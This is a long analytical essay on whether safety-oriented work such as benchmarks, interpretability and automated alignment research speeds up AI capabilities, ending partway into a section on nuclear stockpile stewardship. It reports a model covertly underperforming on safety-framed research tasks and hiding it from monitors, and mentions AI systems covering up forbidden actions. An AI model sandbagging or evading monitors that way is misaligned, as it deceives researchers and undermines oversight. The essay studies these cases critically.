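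Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to hold back as an independent check. Epoch can test any company's models, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had private access to most of the answers on a test that was supposed to compare companies fairly.

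Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in January 2025 and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but by its own account it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu also cited the held-back problems as a safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician said that this set didn't exist yet, according to a forum post by bruce. Epoch promised to tell future contributors, before they agreed to take part, who was paying and who would see their work.

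OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even if it kept its word, it could have used the answers to compare training methods and keep whichever worked best. But OpenAI could have hired mathematicians directly, so Epoch probably saved it a few months of organizing at most. The damage to FrontierMath as an independent test was greater than this benefit to OpenAI, because outsiders could not check the 25.2% score on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

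### Mechanize

Three months after his apology, Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, started a company called Mechanize. It makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data, and its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy".

A benchmark that tests AI agents can also be used to train them. It has a simulated computer, a task and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. A developer can run a model on it once to measure performance, or run the model thousands of times and use the results as rewards, which teaches the model to do the task. Mechanize sells this kind of software to AI labs for training and began with software engineering.

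The founders expect most of the value of AI to come from automating ordinary work, and think the resulting growth could make everyone much richer. They had argued publicly for some time that the usual concerns about AI risk were exaggerated. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed at the institute but also supported faster AI development. He said he had grown more sceptical about the risks as he learned more, and that a ten-year delay could greatly affect the health of his older relatives.

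*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the wave of online criticism that followed the launch. Some critics accused the founders of taking money meant for AI safety and using what they learned to do the opposite. Barnett replied that Mechanize had separate funding and didn't plan to make meaningful use of Epoch's data, tools or benchmarks. He also said he knew of no grant condition about slowing AI down, and that people who once worked for a charity don't owe its donors lifelong agreement.

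He is right about the conditions, as far as the public record shows. Open Philanthropy's notice describes the 2022 grant as general support for research on AI trends, and Epoch delivered that research. One critic suspected that the grants had funded some of the thinking behind Mechanize by paying its founders' salaries, but still agreed that Open Philanthropy hadn't knowingly funded the company.

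A more careful criticism is that the founders made such grants riskier for everyone. A forecasting institute needs staff who disagree about AI risk, because a group of worried people may produce biased forecasts. If sceptics use the experience they gain there to start companies that speed up AI, funders will be tempted to hire people who agree with them. That would make the forecasts less credible, including to the policymakers they are supposed to inform.

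### Do capability tests speed up AI?

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks to measure how well AI agents do difficult, real-world tasks, and it eventually gave $25 million in grants. It hoped that better evidence would narrow disagreement among experts and warn governments of dangerous abilities in advance. Before making the grants, it acknowledged that the benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI but judged that the benefits were greater.

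Ajeya Cotra, who led the program, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer. A test can show investors that a product is nearly ready and show developers which of their ideas work. Because she worried about acting alone on a mistaken judgement, she surveyed 47 senior people who worked on reducing AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were in favour or leaned that way, one leaned against and four had no idea. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn. This was more checking than Open Philanthropy described for its OpenAI grant, but Cotra chose whom to ask, and everyone came from the same small field.

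Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the undecided. He feared that tests would give people false confidence, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if a model failed one. Habryka leaned in favour, as long as the money didn't pay for large training runs.

The program's criteria show how hard it is to design a benchmark that helps people measure AI agents without also helping them improve the agents. Open Philanthropy wanted scores that would rise gradually as agents improved, so it suggested partial credit and a range of tasks from easy to very hard. Both make a test a better early warning, but they also make it more useful for training. A model that fails every attempt at a hard task gets no reward to learn from unless it can earn partial credit, which lets it improve step by step. One grant of about $547,000 went to a team led by Graham Neubig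 of Carnegie Mellon University, who had co-founded a company that builds software agents.

The main reply is that safety policy can't work without such tests. When it launched a second call for proposals in 2025, Open Philanthropy said that many plans for governing AI depend on knowing what a system can do. These include if-then commitments such as Anthropic's original promise to pause. Open Philanthropy also warned that models were already close to the top score on some of the relevant tests, so researchers needed harder ones.

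Anthropic's experience supports both sides. It adopted stronger filters under a policy that included biological-weapons tests, the kind of result Open Philanthropy wanted. But Anthropic couldn't determine from the tests how large the danger was, and its 2026 training pause followed incidents rather than test results.

The case for measurement is strongest when the tests cover specific dangers and a result can change a decision. It is weaker for a general test of mathematics or office work, which is less useful to a regulator deciding what to do and more useful to a developer deciding what to improve. A government also needs a score it can trust, and an independent group can supply one without giving developers the tasks or solutions. Developers can still aim for a higher score on a private test, but they can't train a model on it. FrontierMath lacked these protections, because a developer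 had the solutions and outsiders couldn't check the score.

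## Interpretability research and its use in designing models

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer, which a benchmark score doesn't show. Developers can read all of the billions of numbers that make up a large model, but they mostly can't tell what those numbers do together. *Mechanistic interpretability*, the branch that many AI safety researchers have favoured, looks for the parts of a network that carry out particular steps of its computation.

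The safety argument for interpretability research is that a model's internal activity might reveal deception that behavioural tests miss. A model could pass every such test if it misled people only when it was unlikely to be caught. Anthropic, one of the largest publishers of this research, wants to use it to detect dishonest reasoning and unsafe behaviour.

Understanding how a system works also makes it easier to improve. Within a year, one of Anthropic's early interpretability findings had helped outside researchers design a new kind of language model.

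### Induction heads

Most large language models are Transformers. A Transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, its *attention heads* search the earlier text and copy over relevant information. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) described *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

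A model can complete a repeated name in two steps. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, a head in one layer of the network records at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". When "Harry" next appears, an induction head in a later layer finds the token with the matching record and copies it, so the model predicts "Potter". The same steps work for a name that never appeared in the training data, because they depend only on the text at hand.

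Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major part in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from the text it is given. A later experiment, reported in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), supports this for simple patterns. Researchers switched off the induction heads in three small models that were predicting artificial sequences. The two smallest models fell to chance, and the third did far worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

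### From a finding to a test

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. *State space models* avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size and updating it at each token:

new memory = A × old memory + B × current token

A determines how much of the old memory carries over, and B determines what the current token adds. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

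In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to find out why state space models did worse than transformers at language modeling. In the induction task, a special marker appears partway through a sequence and again at the end, and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs of tokens and must give the partner of one of them. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that the designs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens in different parts of a text.

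Their new design, H3, supplies both. One component stores the last few tokens, another stores information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs by the current input lets the model compare tokens. Fu and colleagues then trained larger versions on ordinary web text and measured their *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

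| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3, whose design drew on a finding about attention heads, closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But when both state space designs included two ordinary attention layers, H3's advantage shrank to 0.2 points, presumably because the attention layers could do the recall themselves. This supports the diagnosis that recall was the weakness, but it also means that designers had a simple fix that required no interpretability research. The team behind Gated State Spaces had already tried it, and Fu and colleagues used attention layers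 in their largest H3 models.

Results on the small tasks also did not always predict results on real text. Gated State Spaces did much worse than S4D on the induction task but slightly better on real text.

### Hyena and Mamba

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the tests harder, with longer sequences and more possible tokens, and used them to choose between versions of a new design. Hyena replaces attention with long filters, which combine information from across the text, and with multiplications that depend on the input. The team described its tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, they also wrote that Hyena would not have been possible without earlier work, including Olsson and colleagues' research.

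A Hyena model with 355 million parameters roughly matched a Transformer of the same size on a large collection of text, using about 20% less computation in training. That saving applied to texts of about 2,000 tokens. At that length, Hyena used the chips less efficiently, so it ran no faster than ordinary attention and slower than an optimized version. It was faster on long texts, reaching 100 times the speed of optimized attention at 64,000 tokens.

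Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, went back to state space models and found another weakness. Earlier designs updated their memory by the same rule at every token, so they couldn't choose what to keep. Mamba makes the rule depend on the token. In its simplest form:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × current token

The model calculates g from the current token. If g is close to 0, the model ignores the token, and if g is close to 1, the token replaces what was in memory.

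Gu and Dao motivated this change with the induction task and with selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Mamba scored 99.8% on selective copying, compared with 57% for H3 and 30% for Hyena. After training on induction sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task perfectly on sequences of about a million tokens. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on a set of common-sense and language tests, compared with 59.1% for a Transformer of the same size and 61.7% for one more than twice as large. Both Transformers had trained on the same data.

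### How much credit interpretability deserves

The induction-head research gave these designers a test that needed little compute and a reason to believe that passing it mattered. A team could train a tiny model, see what it couldn't do and change the design before starting a large training run. The research therefore contributed to capability, and the designers acknowledged this.

Most of the other ingredients came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on an older type of network, and they based H3's structure loosely on an existing form of attention that needs less computation. Selective copying is a variant of an older memory test. Gu and Dao point out that Mamba's update rule generalizes the gates of recurrent neural networks, which researchers had used for decades. Earlier teams had tried limited versions of the rule in state space models, but the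 rule was too slow. Much of Gu and Dao's achievement was an algorithm, unrelated to induction heads, that made it fast on modern chips.

Without Olsson and colleagues' paper, someone would probably have found the same weaknesses using the 2016 recall test. The paper may have saved these teams several months, mainly by showing them which of many possible tests to take seriously. Even if it saved a year, and the resulting designs made AI progress as a whole 1% faster during that year, the frontier would have moved ahead by an extra 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 months, or less than four days.

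A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argued that no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to state-of-the-art models, because extra structure rarely keeps its advantage as models grow. That was a fair summary in 2023. AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, so this line of research has had some commercial use, though not in the most capable models.

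### Whether to publish

H3 worried some safety researchers when it appeared, and their discussion on Twitter helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network easier to interpret that had also made it more capable, but they knew of two capability papers whose researchers confirmed that induction heads had been a core motivation. They also expected interpretability tools to help developers see more quickly whether a change to a model had worked.

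Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share each result. Researchers could publish low-risk work widely, such as a description of one more circuit, and show fundamental insights to a few trusted people first. They warned that having published several minor results without harm is little evidence that publishing a major one is safe, since a few findings will probably have most of the effect.

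Many of the replies relied on the fact that far more people work on capability than on interpretability. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw this as a strong reason to publish. If ten people work on capability for every one on safety, and all are equally productive, then moving every safety researcher to capability would increase capability research by only 10%. Secrecy that made safety researchers half as productive would cut safety research by 50%. A small field loses much of what it has when it can't share its results, while capability researchers have plenty of other ideas to work on.

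A critic in the H3 discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if most of the people who can use a finding work on capability, and capability is the easier problem, the finding will mostly serve capability. Another commenter replied that an easy problem usually has many solutions, so one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem could be extremely valuable. On this view, the number of readers matters less than whether they would soon have found the same thing themselves. They probably would have found induction heads, which favours publishing that work. The case for publishing a discovery that made training ten times cheaper would be weaker.

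Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large and open field and thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse it. He cared more about which projects people chose, because he thought research that is harmful to publish is usually not worth doing. Another participant in the debate pointed out that interpretability also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it and complain, and said he would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could easily look inside their models five years on.

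James Payor liked Anthropic's research on Transformer circuits but thought publishing it had been harmful, partly because it inspired designs like Hyena. He preferred to share such work within a research group or at invitation-only workshops. Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute already kept much of its research private, wanted a large community that shared results internally and promised not to use them to advance AI capability. Newcomers and independent researchers would find such a community hard to join, and nobody in the discussion had a tested way to run one across several organizations.

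Open publication was the better policy for the research that existed in 2023, because the known harm was small and the field needed people. But Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability had done little for capability only because it was still too primitive to be much use for anything. If so, it would start to advance capability just as it started to help with safety.

### What changed by 2026

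The field's main teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind would no longer focus on ambitious reverse-engineering and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety within 18 months.

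One reason is that models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

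A rival designer can learn less from these uses than from induction heads. A monitor that flags dishonest answers doesn't help anyone build a better memory. Its more immediate danger, which Hobbhahn and Chan raised in 2023, is that developers who train a model to avoid being flagged may teach it to hide the problem.

Published evidence that interpretability research has improved the training of leading models is still limited. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* makes the strongest case that it has, crediting studies of attention with many fundamental improvements. Some of those studies examined "attention sinks", tokens that draw a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. But much of this work was informal analysis by people trying to fix a model. It shows that studying a network's internals can improve capability, but not that safety funding was responsible.

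For most of its history, interpretability brought only limited benefits to both safety and capability. The critic in the H3 discussion could name only one new alignment method it had produced by 2023, a way of steering a model by adding to its internal activity. Since then, the safety benefits have grown faster than the known benefits to capability, mostly because researchers chose narrower problems. That advantage may not last. Anthropic's team also wants to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes and predict what training will do to a model. A developer who can find out why a model lies may be able to use the same methods to find out why it fails at mathematics.

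## Building AI to do alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to try to hand most alignment research over to AI. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that *superintelligence*, or AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. It gave itself four years to learn how to control such systems and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. By September 2026 OpenAI had an AI system that could do research tasks lasting a few days. The Superalignment team no longer existed, and OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents to speed up their work in general.

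### The plan

People can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are, so OpenAI expected RLHF to fail for superintelligence. It wanted to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align more capable systems.

People would still have to align the first automated researcher. OpenAI planned to train it using other AI systems to assess work that people find hard to judge. The company would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. To test its methods, it would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the methods caught them.

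Under this plan, people would have AI help in aligning a superintelligence. But a fault in the first automated researcher could affect every system it helps to build, and if it were misaligned, it would be well placed to hide the fault.

An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research. In both fields, researchers think of experiments, write training code, run it and interpret the results. OpenAI relied on this overlap in its recruitment appeal, where it called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited experts who had never worked on alignment to apply. If people can switch between the two fields easily, an AI system with the same skills probably can too, and its developer decides which work to give it.

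The system might even become good at capability research first, because success there is easier to measure.

### What happened to the team

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led Superalignment, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune also reported in May, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

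The promise was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could provide very little at first without clearly breaking the promise. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total supply had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

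The team's best-known study was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). To simulate people supervising a smarter AI, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model and came close to GPT-3.5's level. The result is relevant to alignment, but any developer would like to get good work out of a model without supplying good answers.

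Superalignment probably did little to make automated AI research arrive sooner. The team lasted ten months, and AI companies already had strong commercial reasons to build agents that write code. But OpenAI kept using the team's argument after the team disbanded.

### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met this goal. The paper defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

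OpenAI wants its automated researcher to advance both deep learning and alignment. Alignment was the reason to build one in 2023, but by 2026 it was one of two uses. OpenAI still argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That is true, but it doesn't guarantee how much of the work will go to safety.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents spent less total time working than its human researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. People still set priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

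In a second report under the same main title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

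Doubling the success rate would have made research only about 40% faster in October than in March, if research consisted entirely of such tasks and failed attempts took no time or computing power. People would have had to do 77% of the tasks themselves in March and 54% in October, so they would have worked 1.3 times as fast as without agents in March and 1.85 times as fast in October. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers have to check the agents' work and wait for computing power to run experiments. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

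### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the overall effect comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for the 11 weeks to 29 October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, staffing and the use of computing power. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

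METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

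Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

Outsiders, who could see only the public models, would have had trouble spotting the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend.

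*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. This estimate is the most important claim for judging automated research and the hardest for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

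METR's review is still valuable because Anthropic's own reports had been less reliable. In May METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of how people used the model. In August Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

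### Anthropic's threshold

One way for Anthropic to meet its threshold is to make, or expect to make, two years' worth of progress at the old pace in a single year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

In filings for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added on 2 November that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself.

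Deciding early makes sense, since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders can't assess the forecast. The policy now calls for the company to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by people or models, and do more security and alignment research, but it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down.

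### How fast the loop could run

If AI makes progress twice as fast, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Models improve both because they get more training compute and because researchers find better ways to use it. If each source normally provides half of the growth and only the research speeds up, research progress has to triple for overall growth to double:

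½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so research progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling research progress would then take nine times as much labour, or roughly ten times after she allows for easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate, but self-reports are weak evidence here, as METR's criticism of the February survey shows.

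Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than 7. If each needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and progress slows down. A shortage of chips could stop the process in either case.

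METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding changed some experts' minds. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting fast progress, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 AI would be so good at AI research that a company would rather use it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would likely happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

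### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

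A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. AI may have begun to help more after DeepMind collected its data, or it may have helped the lab keep up a pace that would otherwise have slowed. A lab can also release models faster without improving their capability faster. But DeepMind's October figures show that having AI write most of the code doesn't necessarily make a lab faster. No outside evaluator has published a study of DeepMind like METR's study of Anthropic.

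Anthropic told investors that its business depended on AI improving AI, which gave it a commercial reason to report success, but it also had a commercial reason to stay below a threshold that would bring extra obligations. Despite the redactions, METR's estimate is more convincing than any of the companies' statements about themselves because METR is independent.

### Does safety research speed up too?

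Automation could in principle speed up safety research more than capability research. On Cotra's assumptions, ten times as much labour makes capability research only about 3.2 times as fast, because researchers must wait for experiments. Some safety research, such as finding flaws in a proposed safeguard, needs less computing power. If progress in such work depended three-quarters on labour and one-quarter on computing, ten times the labour would make it about 5.6 times as fast.

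That calculation assumes that agents do safety research as well as they do capability research, and that people can trust the results. People need time to check the results before they can trust them. If checking still left people with a quarter of the work, safety research could never go more than four times as fast, no matter how many agents a company ran.

OpenAI also found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on coding tasks framed as safety research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave the model matched tasks framed as either safety research or capability research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

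This gap was almost absent in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, which included work like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the exact cause.

An AI agent that secretly underperforms is worse for safety research than one that refuses. After a refusal, the researcher can do the experiment another way, but hidden underperformance may lead them to conclude that a good safety idea doesn't work.

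Even a modest difference in speed matters when both kinds of research are moving fast. Suppose capability and safety research had been keeping pace with each other, and automation then makes capability research twice as fast but safety research only 1.5 times as fast. Each year, capability research makes 24 months of progress at the old pace and safety research makes 18. Safety research therefore loses 6 months relative to capability research every year, even though it is moving faster than before.

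### Whether to continue

The case for automating safety research gets stronger as capability research speeds up, because safety researchers who work at the old pace get less done before AI reaches the next level of capability. A company that used agents everywhere except in its safety research would make this worse. OpenAI also hopes automated researchers will help protect important infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents.

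This is a good argument for using existing agents but a weaker one for building better agents, which would also speed up the problem they are supposed to solve. To justify building them on safety grounds, a company has to show that today's agents can't do the necessary work, or that its rivals would build better ones almost as soon anyway. Competition makes the second claim plausible for any one company, but it is much less plausible for all of them together.

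OpenAI concedes much of the case against building AI to do alignment research. It says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, can't assume that safety will keep pace, and may find more capable systems harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules as the company published its progress. Anthropic warned investors that it could lose track of parts of its own research, which might become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. If AI both designs the next model and judges whether that model is safe, people need some independent way to find the AI's mistakes.

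The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a middle position in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He hopes for a period in which AI is capable enough to help a great deal with safety but can't yet overpower people. He argues that developers should put as much AI labour as they can into safety during that period, including better risk assessment and ways to restrain capability. They can get more done if the period lasts longer, so his plan works much better if AI development slows down.

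OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team was an early attempt to reserve resources for alignment research. Amodei's waiting periods before a new model can work on capability are another, since safety researchers can use the model in the meantime. But computing power is easy to redirect. In August 2026 OpenAI put new security restrictions on Astra, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that restricts one model may barely slow a company's research.

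A company would also have to show what its agents were working on. OpenAI's September report sorted their work by stage, such as designing experiments or analysing results, but not by whether it served safety or capability. A safety label alone would be weak evidence, because companies can describe many useful training methods as alignment, and Astra did worse under the safety label. A company could make a stronger commitment by setting aside for safety work a share of all the computing power in use, including new supplies, and letting an outside evaluator check how that share was used and how good the work was.

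## Nuclear weapons science after the end of nuclear testing

In the early 1990s the United States stopped nuclear test explosions and began funding its weapons laboratories to study the weapons through experiments and computer simulations instead. The government presented this work, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, as a way to keep existing warheads reliable under a ban on testing. The program also preserved the laboratories' ability to design new warheads, and the government now uses it partly for that purpose.

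### How the laboratories came to accept a ban

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, competed to design the warheads, and a third, Sandia, did much of the engineering. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, writes in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that Livermore's main product was tests, because other sites manufactured the weapons. In the 1980s the laboratories argued that nobody could be sure, without tests, that ageing weapons would work, and they won the argument.

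American weapons scientists lost the ability to test nuclear weapons after the Cold War. In 1992 Congress passed a testing moratorium, which Senator Mark Hatfield had attached to a bill funding a huge particle accelerator in Texas. President George H. W. Bush thought he needed the accelerator to win the state, so he reluctantly signed. The law allowed up to 15 more tests and prohibited testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

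Hazel O'Leary, Bill Clinton's energy secretary, feared the 15 tests would lead back to regular testing. In May 1993 she asked the laboratory directors to come to Washington and argue for the tests in front of three physicists who favoured a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there, and all agreed it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing if they got the same resources they had received for testing.

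Clinton extended the moratorium that July. Victor Reis, the Energy Department official who led the planning of the new program, said in an interview for *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020) that the laboratories were sceptical at first but would do their best "if resources were available". His team recommended a major new facility and a powerful computer for each laboratory, and expected the program to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl acknowledge in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (2016) that the testing program had cost about the same, so taxpayers would get no "peace dividend".

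In August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, and cited the weapons laboratory directors' assurances that they could maintain the arsenal without tests. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. When he sent it to the Senate, he made American acceptance conditional on the stewardship program. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his defence and energy secretaries lost confidence in a critical weapon.

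The money had helped persuade the laboratories to accept the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Three former senior officials, including Henry Kissinger, had written to senators that the program was not developed enough for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. The United States still kept to its moratorium on testing after the vote.

### What the money bought

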